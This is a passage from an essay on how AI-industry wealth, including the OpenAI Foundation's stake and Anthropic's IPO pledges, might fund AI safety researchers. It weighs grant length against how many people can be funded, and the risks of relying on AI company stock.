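New organisations also need supervisors for junior staff, and supervisors are already scarce. If experienced researchers leave to found an organisation, their old teams may be able to train fewer juniors. MATS's interviews with employers support EA Funds' view that the field trains more people than it can employ, but they suggest that supervisors are at least as scarce as organisations. Paying an experienced manager to build a team would ease the shortage of supervisors more than funding several inexperienced founders to work alone.

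### How much money might arrive?

The Transformative AI Fund takes its forecast of a large increase in donations from Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). She estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended charitable spending across all causes. She based the lower figure on company valuations in May 2026.

| Source | How she valued it | Money for charity |
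|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | About $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | About $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An estimate of their charitable accounts, raised for the higher valuation | About $60 billion |
| Total | | About $370 billion |

Spending 10 per cent of the total each year would come to $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15 per cent, it would be $111 billion, which Ransohoff gives as roughly $100 billion. She calls this napkin maths and notes that the companies could stumble, as FTX did, or donors could spend more cautiously.

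Two people with long experience of philanthropy discussed her estimate in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, thought the numbers were reasonable as orders of magnitude but that the range of possible outcomes was much wider. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At 1.5 per cent, $370 billion would provide less than $6 billion a year.

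That is probably too low for the OpenAI Foundation, whose shares already belong to a charity. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation, which would normally have to pay out 5 per cent a year, or $11 billion on $220 billion. Reich's doubts apply more strongly to individuals, who can put money into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give an immediate tax benefit but have no deadline for spending the money. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20 per cent a year on average.

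Anthropic's stock-market listing, one of the two Stan was waiting for, took place on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation the founders' pledges are worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matching contribution could add $53 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that AI safety research was a likely recipient.

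Funding small grants would take very little of the $37 billion. One-thousandth of it is $37 million, more than the LTFF gave away in its nine years. But many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and will then have to decide what to support, so a researcher whose grant ends in January can't count on the money arriving in time.

### Would more money make awards longer?

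A funder with more money can give longer awards, or give short awards to more people. MATS now gives longer extensions to more fellows than it did in spring 2024. Anthropic raised its stipend but shortened its fellowship. Six-month grants were common at the LTFF even in 2022, when money was plentiful.

A fund can give longer awards without supporting fewer researchers at a time. With a steady income of $10 million a year, it can support 100 people at $100,000 each, whether it commits to them for one year at a time or for three. But with three-year awards it makes only about 33 awards a year, instead of 100 including renewals, so fewer newcomers get a chance.

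To guarantee the three-year awards, the fund would also need a reserve equal to about one year's income, because after paying everyone for the current year it would still owe $6.7 million to the people in their first year and $3.3 million to those in their second. A single windfall could provide this reserve, and the fund could then offer longer awards without supporting fewer people at a time.

Donors who expect a cause to receive much more money soon may not want to hold any back. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports an argument by Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, that a dollar is worth more to a cause before such an influx than after it. Coefficient Giving acted on a similar expectation when it raised its 2026 commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, in what it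 called a one-off surge. If an AI safety fund spent such a surge on one-year grants to newcomers, they would all need renewals just as its budget returned to normal.

The Transformative AI Fund has announced a typical size for its grants but no minimum length. Since it wants to help new projects start, it will probably use extra money to fund more projects before it funds longer ones. Independent researchers are likely to get longer grants only if a funder makes length a goal in itself and sets money aside for the later years.

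### Relying on the AI industry

Nearly 60 per cent of the money in Ransohoff's estimate is OpenAI stock and the rest is Anthropic stock. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price within a week. Some existing philanthropic money also depends on Anthropic's value, because Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and his wife Cari Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a separate nonprofit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes estimates that the stake is up to 0.8 per cent of the company, or more than $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation.

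This resembles the position in 2022, but the likely danger is different. FTX's bankruptcy put both past and future donations at risk. A fall in AI shares would shrink future donations, but a charity that had already sold its shares would keep the cash. If Anthropic lost half its value at listing, the founders' pledges would still be worth $56 billion. The risk is greatest for a researcher whose later payments depend on a donor selling shares each year, much as the FTX Future Fund's grants depended on the exchange's continuing profits.

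If AI companies also stopped hiring when their shares slumped, researchers could lose their grants and their best chance of another job at the same time.

Money from AI companies' staff could also make researchers less willing to criticise those companies, or make outsiders doubt their independence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it refuses funding from AI companies. A widely read post nevertheless accused it of a conflict of interest because of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Protos reported the accusation without verifying it.

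A fund with many donors would be less likely to close because one person changed their mind. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, and KSL reports that the company has 5,300 staff. That makes more than 2,000 possible donors, who may disagree about which research to support. But they all hold shares in the same company, so a fall in the share price would leave them all with less to give.
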